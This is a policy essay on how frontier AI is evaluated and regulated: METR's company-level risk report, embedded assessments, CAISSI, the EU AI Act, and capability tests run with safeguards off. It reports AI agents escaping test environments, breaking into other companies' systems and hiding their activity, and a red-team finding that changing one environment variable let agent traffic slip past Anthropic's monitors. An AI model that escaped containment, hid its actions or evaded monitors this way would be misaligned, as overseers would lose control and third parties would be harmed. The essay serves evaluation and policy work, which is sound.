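The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements with developers predate the change. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the center had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release. Its stated purpose is to measure frontier capabilities and improve AI security, and the government's AI plan directs it to lead assessments related to national security. This remit does not rule out testing propensities, but the emphasis is on what an adversary could do with a model.

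The agreements are also voluntary. The Next Web notes that companies can withdraw at any time and that no statute requires evaluation before release. A developer that expected a bad result could therefore decline the test.

The center's independence is also in question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that staff were reporting to the White House, that the center had no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The center may still be giving the government useful warnings in private, but other developers can't learn from unpublished results, and the public can't judge whether the tests are any good.

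### Assessing a company instead of a model

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI capabilities were improving. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a model release.

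It organised the evidence under three headings that a detective would recognise:

- means, or what harmful actions the agents could take
- motive, or whether they might attempt such actions
- opportunity, or whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards

These correspond closely to capability, propensity and the strength of the deployed system's defences. METR uses "motive" to mean only attempts, which an evaluator can count, although the word is open to the category-error objection.

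METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find it or shut it down. A later METR (2026) progress report helps explain this limit. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

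The July break-in happened about four months later. OpenAI had launched the agents involved itself, so it wasn't quite the rogue deployment that METR had described. But hundreds of agents cooperated for days without the company understanding what they were doing. Investigators could reconstruct the break-in partly because the agents hid their activity poorly. METR had expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months.

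The pilot's terms limited what it could establish. Any company could have left silently before approving the release of its non-public information, so a company with something to hide could easily have avoided disclosing it. Participants could redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR explicitly mentioned this only if it thought the omissions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR, which depended on good relations with the companies, also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements.

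### Embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, a group led by researchers at the policy organisation GovAI, want to make this kind of access routine. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and have similar access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do the same job. They recommend that such assessments cover at least three things: how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models are aligned throughout their development. The first two concern the system and the third the model.

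METR's first pilot shows what evaluators can gain from this access. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing one environment variable (a setting that software reads when it runs) made Anthropic's system misclassify traffic from internal agents, which made monitors much less likely to look at it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the same model through an ordinary interface wouldn't have encountered that setting.

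*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, makes the same case about timing. It argues that tests of a final model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the July incident supports it, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

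Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer should be able to show about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. These are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests found no propensity for it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning. Only the second rests on propensity tests in the usual sense. That seems wise because models often recognise tests, and a model that behaves well in them might still have left evidence in the training records or in the logs of its everyday work.

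Developers have reasons to refuse assessments. Evaluators will see trade secrets, and they may find things that damage the company in court. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments stay voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues draw their remedies from other industries, such as the US rule that certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. They accept that some of the risk to reputation has to remain, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would be worthless.

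More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on keeping evaluators honest. It asks companies to use several organisations with different expertise, let the evaluators keep editorial control, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

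Anthropic has begun to put the idea into practice. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), six METR staff received nearly the same access in October as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, but it can still make redactions. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

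That may be a legitimate reason, and METR disclosed both the redactions and how much they mattered to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't check it. Cotra raises the more basic problem that companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so even evaluators with greater access may not know what to check.

### What the law covers

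The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to putting both framings into one set of rules. Signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models agree to consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet or acting without human approval. These signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

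The Code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act attaches heavier consequences to a bad result than any other regime described here. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

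But these duties fall on companies that provide models. The Code doesn't cover a firm that builds an office assistant on somebody else's model, although the firm decides what the assistant can read, which tools it has and who checks its work. The Act has separate rules for AI systems, but the strictest apply to uses that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. A model provider can estimate what affordances its customers will add, but the estimate may be wrong. The experiments with production harnesses showed that the same model can behave very differently after such changes.

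The law is also less clear about models that a developer uses only internally. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the law's scope.

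The Act's text gives the lawyers some support. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, and the main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. The exemption also has a sensible purpose. Developers need to find out what a dangerous model can do, and they might test less if every experiment could lead to a fine.

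However, the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did attack real companies. OpenAI could answer that it never planned a real-world test, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory experiment into one. But OpenAI also sells GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was already on the market in July, an exemption for work done before release is harder to apply to the agents that ran on it. If the investigations go ahead, they may settle whether Europe's rules cover the stage of development at which these incidents happened.

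Some American states approach internal use more directly. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the law, including its requirement to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess risks. Both laws let developers choose most of the tests, so a company could satisfy an auditor by following a framework that overlooks propensities.

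### Capability tests without safeguards

Work on one risk can make the other worse, even under a regime that formally covers both. Capability tests are the clearest example. To find out how much a criminal could do with a model, evaluators switch off safeguards that also restrain the model when no criminal is involved.

OpenAI wasn't unusual in doing this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models during cyber tests, and notes that the models ran without the cyber safeguards in the company's released products, "as is standard". One outside partner had built all four misconfigured tests. Charnock and colleagues mention an August report that a Meta model had also reached the internet during a cyber test and compromised another company's systems.

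The tests had removed one layer of protection without adding an equally good one, because Anthropic also had no reliable way to notice the incidents. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. Anthropic discovered a fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

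If evaluators left the safeguards on, they would mostly measure refusals. But the usual filters sort actions by type, and evaluators could sort them by target instead. A monitor could let the agent attack the assigned machine by any method and stop it as soon as it touched another machine. Developers could also test propensities first, because at present a model may take its most dangerous capability test, with its safeguards off, before anyone has measured how often it leaves the task's boundaries.

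Some of the conflict between safety and accuracy would remain. The safest test environment has no internet connection, and AISI and Anthropic have both cut off live access for such tests. But a real criminal's agent could look up manuals, download tools and read about newly discovered flaws, so a test without internet access may underestimate what the criminal could achieve.

### Side effects of training against misuse

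Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and some people suspect that this training produces unwanted behaviour elsewhere. The evidence for that is much weaker. It comes mainly from a forum post from November 2026, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis.

Training that punishes a model for whatever looks like misuse could teach it to avoid the appearance of misuse more than the harm itself. In PropensityBench, some models used forbidden tools far more often once the tools had innocent names. Such training would likely produce this behavior, but the benchmark didn't test its cause. In OpenAgentSafety, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was among the best of seven models at resisting malicious users and the worst on harmless requests. This is suggestive, but the models differed in too many ways to show that one caused the other.

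There is better evidence for the more general idea that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards it sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent purpose of the behaviour mattered too. However, this experiment taught a model to do harm, and the effects of teaching a model to refuse harm may not spread in the same way.

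Developers are well placed to find out whether training a model against misuse changes its propensities. They sometimes make "helpful-only" versions of their models, without the training to refuse, so that evaluators can measure capabilities. They could run the same propensity tests on the helpful-only version and the ordinary one, using harmless jobs that neither would refuse, and compare how often each breaks a rule. The two versions would have to be otherwise identical, or the comparison would have the same weakness as the one between seven different models. Until someone does this, a cautious developer can repeat its propensity tests after each round of training against misuse. If a company's misuse and alignment teams each look only at their own scores, they are unlikely to notice such a side effect.

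### The regimes compared

The table lists the main arrangements. A dash means the regime imposes no binding consequence or doesn't specify what evaluators should look for.

| Regime | What it examines | Misuse or the model's own tendencies | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025 version) | Models and their safeguards | Capabilities set the thresholds; propensities are evidence about safeguards | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
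| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025 version) | Models and their safeguards | Capabilities, both for misuse and for undermining human control | A review of whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Models, with internal and external use argued separately | Both | A worse published rating, with further steps largely at Anthropic's discretion |
| AISI | Mainly models | Both | — |
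| CAISSI | Models, before and after release | Mainly capabilities that matter for national security | — |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' internal use | The agents' own tendencies, with the capabilities and safeguards that determine the harm | — |
| EU Code and AI Act | General-purpose models, including their affordances | Both | The provider shouldn't proceed; the Commission can restrict the model or impose a fine |
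| California's SB 53, on internal use | Developers' own assessments of internal use | — | A summary to the state |

Three of the four dashes in the table are for the outside testers, AISI, CAISI and METR. They can warn a developer, and two of them publish their findings, but none can make the developer stop. The fourth dash is in the row for California, which requires developers to hand over their assessments of internal use but lets them decide whether those assessments measure propensities.

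Another gap, which the table doesn't list, is that none of these arrangements requires anyone to regularly test how a finished product behaves with honest users once a bank or a dental practice has connected it to its own files.
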